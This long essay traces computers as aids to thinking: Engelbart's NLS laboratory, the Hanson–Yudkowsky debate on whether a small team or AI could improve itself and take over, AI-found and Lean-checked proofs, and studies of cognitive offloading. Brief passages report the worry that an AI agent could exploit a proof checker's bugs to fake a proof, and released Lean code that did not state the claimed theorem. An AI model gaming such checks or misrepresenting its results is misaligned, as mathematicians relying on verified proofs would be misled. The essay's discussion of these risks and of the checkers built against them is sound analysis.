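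Engelbart had originally wanted controlled experiments with specially trained subjects. By 1962 he preferred to build rough tools fast, because using them would show the team what to build next. He thought that if the tools worked, the gains would be plain without careful measurement, and that if nothing was obvious after a year or so, the team should become more scientific. Although this was a sensible way to invent things, it was a poor way to find out how much the inventions improved anybody's thinking. Without good measurements, later arguments about his programme have had few facts to draw on.

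### The laboratory and the 1968 demonstration

By then Licklider had moved to the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), where he had money to spend on computing. According to History of Information's *Douglas Engelbart Issues "Augmenting Human Intellect"*, the 1962 report led Licklider to fund Engelbart's laboratory, the Augmentation Research Center.

The team followed its own advice from the start. Its early equipment included a typewriter that punched paper tape and a program that carried out editing instructions. Engelbart noted in a further report, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1965), that he had composed much of the rough draft on the system it described. The laboratory's main product was NLS, short for "oN-Line System". By 1968 one time-shared computer served twelve workstations with screens, according to Engelbart and English in *A Research Center for Augmenting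 Human Intellect* (1968). The programmers also wrote their own programming languages and tools for making compilers, and they read and edited the code of NLS in NLS.

On 9 December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the system for 90 minutes to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He moved a pointer with a mouse, which his laboratory had invented. He typed a shopping list, sorted it into categories, and followed links from one piece of text to another. Colleagues in Menlo Park appeared on the screen by video and worked on the same document with him. Charles Irby, in *Doug Engelbart Introduction*, also credits him with the first demonstrations of text mixed with graphics and of two people viewing a shared screen. People later called the event "the Mother of All Demos".

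The audience saw a skilled user do things that almost nobody had seen a computer do, but saw no evidence that NLS users solved harder problems than other people, or solved them better. Engelbart also could not have done most of what he did without the system running, although a user who had learned to organize an argument as a linked outline might have kept doing so on paper.

### Why the programme stalled

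The laboratory lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its staff dispersed. William English, who had built the first mouse, left in 1971 for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), and others followed. In the late 1970s SRI passed NLS on to Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Engelbart kept refining his ideas and was still calling for investment in them in 2003, in *Improving Our Ability to Improve*.

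Funding cuts explain when the laboratory declined better than why. Without measurements, nobody can tell whether the cuts were partly a judgement on the results. Sponsors would have had a strong reason to keep paying if they had seen many teams become far more productive with NLS. But agencies also change their priorities, and the benefits of a new way of working take time to show.

The departures had more to do with a disagreement between Engelbart, who believed in teams sharing a large computer, and many younger programmers, who wanted a small computer for each person. Losing the people who left hurt the laboratory badly, but it should have helped the ideas spread, because they knew NLS as well as anyone and had a rich company behind them. PARC adopted the mouse and built it into a personal computer, the Alto, in 1973, but left behind much of the method that Engelbart considered more important.

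The keyset, a small device with five keys, suggests why. NLS users worked it with one hand and the mouse with the other, typing each letter by pressing a particular combination of keys, like a chord on a piano. An expert could enter text and commands without letting go of the mouse. Both devices came from the same laboratory, appeared in the same demonstration and were available on the Alto. People can use a mouse within minutes, but they have to learn the key combinations to use the keyset. According to the notes to *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing*, the keyset never became as popular as the mouse.

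This fits the view that buyers preferred easy tools to powerful ones, but the keyset may also have failed because everyone already had an ordinary keyboard that did most of its job, whereas nothing else did the job of the mouse. Engelbart's wider methods required much more effort than the keyset. For some kinds of research, he had been willing to consider changes that needed years of special training.

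Engelbart predicted in 1963 that the market would be slow, with new equipment normally arriving in small steps that each changed old habits only a little. Research was supposed to speed this up by showing ambitious people a better way to work, so that they would demand more radical machines. His 1968 demonstration impressed them, but they didn't go on to demand those machines.

Engelbart's admirers blame researchers and industry for not realizing the potential of his work. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* holds that research and market forces took a different course and fell far short of what he had shown was possible. Paul Saffo, introducing him at a symposium in 1998, said the industry still had not worked out how to use ideas that were thirty years old, according to the text published as *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence* (Engelbart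 and Ruilifson, 1999). They may be right, but people accept years of training to fly aircraft or perform surgery, and firms pay for training when they can see the return. If a few months with NLS had made an office several times more productive, it is surprising that no competitor found out and profited from it.

The training seems the most important cause, because it explains which inventions spread and which did not. The laboratory's own attempt ended because it lost funding and staff, but those losses don't explain why Xerox and its successors, which had the money and many of the people, chose the parts that were easy to learn. The experiments the laboratory decided not to run might have shown whether the harder parts would have been worth the effort.

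### The 2008 exchange about Engelbart

On his blog in November 2008, Robin Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool, whose staff would improve a set of tools, use them to improve the tools again, and pull so far ahead that the company could in effect take over the world. Hanson said Engelbart had come closer to this than anyone else he knew of. Engelbart had understood before almost everyone that computers could help improve computer tools, knew in detail what the tools would look like, and had run a skilled team for years. Hanson asked why such a good candidate had not raced ahead.

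His own answer, in *Friendly Teams*, was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up in a large community of people who make and use the tools. He doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. The team's tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving those tools.

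The history of the mouse supports Hanson's answer. Engineers at several companies spent about fifteen years after the demonstration making the mouse cheap and reliable, and designing software that ordinary people could use with it. His answer also agrees with Muthukrishna and Henrich's account of the collective brain. It is weaker as an account of what was possible, because Engelbart's small team lost its funding after a few rounds of the loop, too few to show how far it would have got.

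Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had overestimated how much of thinking a computer could help with. People notice the words they type and the paragraphs they move, but not the brain processes that produce a good sentence or argument. If Engelbart thought that struggling with the typewriter made up ten times more of the work of writing than it really did, a tool he expected to make writers 20 percent better would make them only 2 percent better. In his view, better software therefore did little for the part of the mind that invents the next tool.

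The factor of ten is Yudkowsky's assumption. Licklider's record that chores took up most of his day doesn't necessarily count against it, because Yudkowsky's argument requires only that a rarer step, such as thinking of the right thing to plot, limits the pace of discovery. Yudkowsky went too far in doubting that anything a person sees or does could rewire the brain's circuits in the way required. Learning to read does rewire them, but that rewiring isn't known to make people more inventive. His doubt about turning an average computer user into another Engelbart is therefore still reasonable.

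His second argument does not depend on any theory of the brain. A small team gets nearly all its technology from outside. If it creates 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work speeds up that progress by only half a percent. However quickly Engelbart's programmers could edit their code, they still had to wait for other companies to make faster processors and cheaper memory. The team could keep a tool that made its members, say, 10 percent more productive, or sell it and make everyone 10 percent more productive. Neither choice would put it far ahead. These percentages are illustrations too, but the argument holds for any small group that depends on a large industry, and it is the best explanation for why Engelbart's group in particular did not get far ahead. It is also close to Hanson's explanation, since in both the problem is that other people did too much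 of the necessary work.

Some readers of the blog rejected the premise that Engelbart had failed. One argued that the whole computing industry, with the internet and search engines, was the UberTool. He wrote that nobody could arrange the two billion transistors of the next processor without the processors already on sale. Another thought that an intelligence explosion was already under way in society as a whole.

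They were right that the loop exists. Yudkowsky agreed that computer mice had taken over the world, but as part of a broad, slow cascade that blended into ordinary economic growth. That does not answer Hanson's question about one group outrunning the rest, because when everyone can buy the improved tools, nobody gains much of a lead from them. Yudkowsky also wanted to reserve "FOOM", his word for an explosion, for growth that is very fast compared with the people watching it. A reader complained that by this definition the explosion would always lie ahead of anyone taking part, like the end of a rainbow. Another replied that the participants might not be people.

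Hanson had ended by asking why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to improve itself and take over if a small team with excellent tools could not. Yudkowsky replied that the case would be different if the tool were itself a mind and could do more and more of outside engineers' work. The example of Engelbart's laboratory doesn't settle their disagreement, because NLS helped programmers write and organize their work but could not do it for them.

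## Computer-assisted proof in mathematics

Computers have taken over some of the reasoning in mathematics, which they did not do in Engelbart's laboratory. They have checked lists of cases too long for a person to work through, verified proofs one logical step at a time and, most recently, found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades.

### Checking cases: the four colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the English counties and found that he needed only four colours to make neighbouring counties differ. He asked whether four were enough for every map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved in 1976 that four colours are always enough, using more than 1,000 hours of computer time.

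There are infinitely many maps, so Appel and Haken first had to reduce the problem to a finite list. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Four colours are then enough for any map with fewer countries. In a map of n countries where as many as possible touch, there are 3n − 6 borders. Each border belongs to two countries, so the average number of neighbours is

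2(3n − 6) ÷ n = 6 − 12/n

This is below 6, so at least one country has five neighbours or fewer. There are three possibilities:

- **Three neighbours or fewer.** Remove the country, colour the smaller map with four colours, then put the country back in a colour its neighbours don't use. The map did not need five colours after all.
- **Four neighbours.** The same method works unless the neighbours use all four colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in order around the country. Starting from the red neighbour, swap red and blue in every country linked to it by a chain of red and blue ones. If the chain does not reach the blue neighbour, red is now free. If it does, it walls off the green neighbour from the yellow one, and swapping green and yellow from the green neighbour frees green.
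- **Five neighbours.** Alfred Kempe published an argument in 1879 that made two swaps at once. Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that the two can interfere with each other.

To deal with the third case, Appel and Haken listed fewer than 2,000 clusters of countries, at least one of which must appear in any map where every country has five or more neighbours. They then had to show that none could appear in a smallest map needing five colours. For each cluster, a program tested whether every possible colouring of the surrounding ring of countries could be extended inwards, if necessary after colour swaps. A ring of 14 countries, the largest they allowed, has 199,291 essentially different colourings.

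Many mathematicians disliked Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem because no person could check the computer's calculation. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who accepted the proof was relying on something like an experiment, because they had to trust that the machine had behaved as expected. A later check found a significant mistake in the part Appel and Haken had done by hand, which they corrected. In 2005 Georges Gonthier verified a simpler version of the whole proof, with 633 clusters, in a proof assistant called Coq.

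Gonthier's work answered the doubts about correctness, but not the complaint that the proof does little to explain why four colours are enough. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston attributed the controversy less to such doubts than to "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof".

### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a grocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74 percent of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with his student Samuel Ferguson. Hales gave each ball and its close neighbours a score, and showed that any denser packing must include a cluster scoring above a certain limit. Such a cluster could take only about 5,000 general shapes. A computer ruled out each shape by calculating how high its score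 could go, which meant solving about 100,000 optimization problems in all.

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture came to about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of 12 referees to check it. After four years, the panel's head, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that the referees were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that they had "run out of energy". The journal published the proof in 2005.

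The dozen expert referees had found no serious fault, but they ran out of time and attention. Hales decided to have software verify everything, including the text, and he and his collaborators finished in 2014. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the formal proof took about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. The team also found and repaired errors in the original text.

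### What Lean does

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Hales used two older ones, but the most popular among mathematicians is now Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement. P and Q are any two propositions, ∧ means "and", and h is a proof that P and Q are both true. The theorem is that Q and P are then both true. The second line is the proof. It combines the right half of h, which proves Q, with the left half, which proves P, in that order.

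The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, then checks that each piece proves what it should. If someone wrote h.left first, the kernel would reject the proof, because that position requires a proof of Q and h.left is a proof of P. The kernel checks longer proofs in the same way, whether a person or an AI system wrote them.

Lean can check a proof, but a person still has to read the statement being proved and decide whether it is the theorem they had in mind. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a plausible but false version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, though its kernel will never accept a proof of it.

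### Proofs found by AI in 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A simple argument gives an upper limit. The points one unit from a given point lie on a circle, and two such circles cross at most twice, so any two points have at most two unit-distance neighbours in common. If each point has d such neighbours on average, counting pairs of neighbours gives

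n × d(d − 1)/2 ≤ 2 × n(n − 1)/2

This makes d at most about √(2n), and the number of unit distances at most about 0.7 × n^(3/2). Erdős also found that a square grid of suitable size gives n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances for some constant c, where the exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians then published a shorter, somewhat simpler and more general version of the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). According to them, the model produced the mathematics in one shot, and people improved only the exposition, with help from OpenAI's Codex. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called the solution "a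 milestone in AI mathematics".

The second case is a formula that anyone can check. A polynomial map takes each point (x, y, z) to another point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches volume near a point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map can be undone nearby. The Jacobian conjecture said that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be undone everywhere. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that came out of work with Anthropic's Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that Akhil Mathew had prompted the question. The new coordinates are:

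(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, found the counterexample very quick to verify but hard to explain. For a map of degree seven in three variables, 1,329 coefficients of the Jacobian determinant have to cancel, but each polynomial in the map has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A random search would almost certainly never find the counterexample.

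The mathematician Terence Tao posted an explanation on his blog, What's new. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic gives a cubic. Once the scale of the factors is fixed, a cubic with three different roots can come from three different pairs, because any of the roots could belong to the linear factor. Knowing roughly where the linear factor's root is identifies the pair. The multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not globally. The remaining step is to reduce this to ordinary three-dimensional space, which works for one kind of slice. Tao could verify that by calculation but had no fully satisfying geometric reason for it. He used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations.

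AI systems have also formalized existing proofs. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, and its proof fills about 15,000 pages by many mathematicians. In 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that its AI system had proved the classification in Lean. The difficulty was again checking that the formal statement was right. Buzzard counted about 5,600 lines of definitions in it, including those of the exceptional groups that belong to no family, and had met nobody who claimed to have checked those carefully. He thought Axiom's proof was the best evidence that the statement was right. This is reasonable, because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false.

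### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. It implies that the primes are spread roughly as evenly as possible.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. A person reading one line every two seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than three years to get through it. The day after its release, a statement titled Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. They had checked four things, following questions that Buzzard had set out eight days earlier:

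1. The statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

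The fourth check addressed a recent worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug in one of Lean's checkers instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some people wondered about this when AI models had become very good at finding such bugs. He has not seen an agent do it without being asked to, but he wrote con-leche in response, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

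*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error. This took about a day and gave a much firmer verdict than that of the Kepler referees, who were 99 percent certain after four years. But the referees had at least tried to follow the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

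### Trust and the division of labour

People used to accept a long proof partly because they trusted its author and the few experts who had read it. With a proof assistant, strangers can combine their work without trusting one another, because the software checks every contribution. Mathlib has more than 700 contributors and, by Hales's count, nearly 300,000 theorems. In September 2024 Tao started a project in which several dozen people, along with automatic provers, settled about 22 million questions about whether one algebraic law implies another. By 2025 they had checked every answer in Lean, which involved more arguments than any single referee could have read.

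Proofs with Lean code still require trust, much of it now that the code matches the claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, nearly half of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without code were later retracted because of a sign error. But Buzzard pointed out on Xena that in about 38 cases the code that came with a paper did not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, announced a registry of Lean proofs because people who do not know Lean find it hard to check whether the code matches the claim.

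A valid Lean proof can also accompany a faulty written one. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow. They found that the Lean version did not follow the written argument. The theorem is still proved, but a mathematician studying the paper cannot rely on the Lean code to verify each step in it.

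Formalization has become much less laborious. In March 2026 the company Math Inc. had AI formalize the proof of the best packing of spheres in 24 dimensions, in about as many lines as Hales's team had needed for three dimensions. In September Anthropic's AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines. Line counts exaggerate the difference, since people later cut the sphere-packing code from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. Even so, Anthropic's AI took 11 days to do a job that Buzzard had been leading a team to do. He congratulated Anthropic in Xena's *FLT* (2026), and noted that it had formalized a 1995 account of the proof rather than the more modern argument he was working on.

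Some mathematicians welcome AI's help, while others want the work done more carefully. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes using AI to formalize his papers and improve his research, and gives instructions for others. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are optimistic about AI but fear that a rush to formalize everything would probably do "lasting damage". Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, is harsher about OpenAI's release. She argues that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to tell other mathematicians which steps are new and where the ideas came from, and that OpenAI did not.

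The amount of human reasoning that goes into an AI-assisted proof varies widely. Torres cites a *Quanta* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Even Alpöge said that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end.

### Do mathematicians understand more?

Thurston thought that the point of mathematics was to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems was only one way to do it. He learned this from his work in the 1970s on foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He proved one result after another, and other mathematicians left the subject, partly because they heard that he was leaving little for them to prove. He came to think that his papers had conveyed too little of the understanding behind them. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he spent more time explaining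 his way of thinking, and proved fewer theorems himself while others proved more.

An AI system that proves hundreds of theorems in a month could have a similar effect on much of mathematics. Sanderson (2026) writes in *If math is more than proof* that many mathematicians now believe proofs were always a proxy for the real aim, understanding, and are no longer a reliable one. He proposes giving academic credit for explaining well why a result is true. Tao, too, wants his colleagues to care less about being first and more about what he calls digestion, which includes explaining a proof, refereeing it and finding its natural form.

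In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and would reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share and understand. They are right that the Lean code has not yet given anyone much insight, but "empty" is too strong. Mathematicians have published many theorems that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and they can now drop the condition. People can use a theorem without knowing how to prove it, as engineers often do.

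Experts have made the most progress in understanding proofs that were short or that they began studying quickly. Mathematicians explained the unit distance disproof and the Jacobian counterexample within weeks. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that experts had also made sense of an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof of the full hypothesis will take longer to understand. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked it as the least understood of three AI-assisted results announced the same day, and a first look suggested that it draws on some of the most advanced theory in the subject.

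A mathematician who has followed Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample can reconstruct its main idea without a computer, which passes the removal test, much as a trained pupil can calculate without the abacus. In the case of the Riemann proof, a mathematician without the software would know that the hypothesis is true but could not give the argument. Both mathematicians have gained knowledge. Nobody has tested for transfer, meaning whether people who work with Lean or AI get better at proving unrelated theorems, and nothing in their accounts suggests a larger working memory.

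So far, the evidence suggests that more mathematics gets done with less human reasoning per theorem. The tools themselves easily pass the reinvestment test, since any theorem in Mathlib can help to prove the next one, and Breitner built his checker with a formal proof of its own reliability. People contribute to this process by choosing problems, writing definitions and explaining results, but with almost every major result in 2026, the proving itself depended less on them.

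## Calculators, search engines and AI assistants

Every day, most people use a calculator to multiply, a phone to remember appointments or a chatbot to draft letters. Mathematicians who leave a proof to an AI system are doing the same with a harder task. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means leaving all or part of a mental task to an outside aid. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) defines it broadly enough to include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture.

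The removal test has given mixed results for these aids. Working unaided, people who had used them have sometimes done worse than people who never had them, sometimes equally well and occasionally better.

### When people offload

People offload mental work partly because they doubt their own abilities. For example, someone who expects to forget what to buy writes a shopping list. In the Psychonomic Society's *For a cognitive boost, offload it*, Annika Boldt and Sam Gilbert discuss their research on how confidence guides the decision to offload. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, a review of research on reminders, concludes that reminders work very well, but that individuals have lasting biases in how readily they use them.

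Offloading information can help people remember other things. In a 2015 study by Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone, people studied one computer file of words and then another. They remembered more of the second file if they had been able to save the first before studying the second, presumably because they no longer had to keep the first file's words in mind.

Offloading memory can also leave people unable to check the aid they rely on. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, experimenters secretly added an item to information that participants had stored externally. Participants rarely noticed, and often remembered the false item as real.

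### Calculators in mathematics lessons

*Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) combined 53 studies of school pupils from 1984 to 2000. When pupils could use calculators in the test, those who had used them in lessons did better at calculation and problem-solving, whatever their age or ability.

In tests taken without calculators, low-ability pupils of all ages, and average pupils in high school, were better at pencil-and-paper arithmetic if they had used calculators in lessons. Calculators made no difference for younger average pupils or for high-ability pupils. Problem-solving improved at all ages. An earlier meta-analysis by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart had found one exception, in fourth grade, where average pupils who used calculators heavily fell behind in basic skills.

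These results come from classes that added calculators to traditional lessons, so the pupils were still learning written methods. They show that calculators do little harm alongside practice, but are much weaker evidence of what would happen if calculators replaced it. Ellington also found too few data to tell whether the gains lasted, and none that could show whether they transferred. A later review by the Education Endowment Foundation, *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*, recommends that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day, and that older pupils use them often enough to learn when not to.

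### Search engines and memory

In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments on what became known as the Google effect. In one, people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Those who thought the computer would erase the statements recalled more of them than those who thought it would save them. Asking people to remember the statements made little difference. In another experiment, people saved each statement in a named folder. They could recall about half of the folders but less than a quarter of the statements.

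A third experiment had people answer hard general-knowledge questions and then name the colours in which words appeared. They were slower when the word was the name of a search engine, which suggested that the hard questions had made them think of looking up the answers. A project that repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* failed to reproduce this result in 2018. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* reported a further attempt, which had no clear success either.

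The typing experiment has held up better, though in 2021 Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm reported that people remembered saved information less well only if they had reason to think the saving was reliable. In their 2024 meta-analysis, *Google effects on memory*, Gong and Yang found stronger effects among people using phones than among people using computers, and weaker effects among people who already knew more.

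Even if the typing result is sound, it does not show that search engines weaken memory. The people who expected the computer to save the statements may have had good memories but tried less hard to remember them. To test Plato's worry about memory, researchers would need to compare how much users and non-users can remember when they know they must. *Smartphones and Cognition*, a 2017 review, found limited evidence that mobile devices tangibly affect memory.

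### A chatbot in Turkish classrooms

A chatbot can take over far more of a pupil's work than a calculator can. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects learning among nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school. They assigned some classes to a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, some to a tutoring version and some to no AI.

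In each of four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Pupils without AI practised with their notes and textbook. The tutoring version gave hints instead of answers, and its instructions included correct solutions and common mistakes that teachers had supplied. The table gives average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as earlier grades.

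| Help during practice | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutoring version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice than pupils who used textbooks without AI, but 17 percent lower in the exam, a drop of about five marks or a fifth of a standard deviation. The tutoring version avoided nearly all of this harm. Pupils who used it scored more than twice as high in practice as the textbook group, but no better in the exam.

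The plain chatbot probably did harm because pupils skipped the work. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" The chatbot gave the right answer only 51 percent of the time, but its logical errors do not seem to have been the main problem. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* compared practice problems that the chatbot usually got right with ones it usually got wrong, and found that these errors made little difference to how pupils later did on the matching exam problems. Pupils with the plain chatbot wrongly thought they had learned as much as anyone, while those with the tutoring version overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

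Each exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment does not show how long the loss lasts.

### Adults who lose their assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a loss of similar size in American adults after about fifteen minutes. In the larger experiment on fractions, some people had an AI assistant for the first 11 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. Of the 585 people in the analysis, those who had had the assistant solved 71 percent of the last three problems, compared with 77 percent for the others. An earlier experiment found a bigger gap, but the way it excluded people probably left weaker participants in the AI group.

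How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The 61 percent who mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had the assistant. All the groups had started at a similar level, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less. Nobody earned more for a correct answer, and some people may have been annoyed at losing the assistant halfway through.

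Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with a code library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could produce the complete solution. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the assisted developers averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The assisted developers were not significantly faster, because some spent much of their time writing questions to the AI.

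Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants working. Developers who repeatedly had the AI fix their errors averaged 24 percent on the quiz, and those who delegated all the coding averaged 39 percent. Developers who asked only about concepts averaged 65 percent. Those who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code averaged 86 percent, the highest of any group. These averages are suggestive at most, because they come from about 26 people spread over six patterns of use.

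Newspapers gave more attention to a study at MIT by Nataliya Kosmyna and her colleagues, who recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. Only 18 people returned for the last session, in which they switched between ChatGPT and no aid, and Liu and colleagues count the study among those limited by small samples. A more basic problem with reading it as evidence of harm is that people who let a program write much of an essay can be expected to think less while doing so.

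### Doctors and colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish clinics that had begun using this software. In colonoscopies done without it, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent before its introduction to 22.4 percent afterwards. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this drop as a signal that needs testing, because comparing two periods can't rule out other changes, such as different patients or heavier workloads.

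*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors used AI software and then worked without it. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
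| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither inexperienced nor experienced doctors were significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The Polish fall corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73. The Norwegian confidence intervals run from 0.79 to 1.34 for inexperienced doctors and from 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced ones, so they just exclude a fall that large, but not a smaller one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

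The two studies measured slightly different things, but the Norwegian one makes it less likely that such software generally erodes doctors' skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even report, in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own. However, they compared only six doctors and used existing records.

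### Gains that outlasted the aid

The most informative evidence of a lasting gain comes from patent lawyers. David Autor and his colleagues randomly gave some of them an AI drafting tool for three months and then tested everyone without it. The newsletter The Signal reports that the trial covered 133 lawyers at 11 firms, and that those who had used AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others. Senior lawyers accounted for the advantage. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), junior lawyers who had used AI gained nothing on average, but more of them did either well or badly than in the control group. AI may have sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

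Yao also cites research on call-centre staff who used an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. When the assistant broke down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

About 100 law students at the University of Minnesota wrote a memo combining several legal sources, and some of the students used AI. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, the benefit of using AI carried over to a later task, when nobody had AI. The researchers had expected the opposite. Since the later task used the same legal principles, the students who had used AI may have learned those principles from a better memo without becoming better at legal reasoning in general.

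*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) has the same limitation. Some people did a task with AI and others did it without, and then everyone answered questions about the task unaided. Less-educated people who had used AI did modestly better than those who had not, but for more-educated people the difference was too small to be reliable.

### Practice explains much of the pattern

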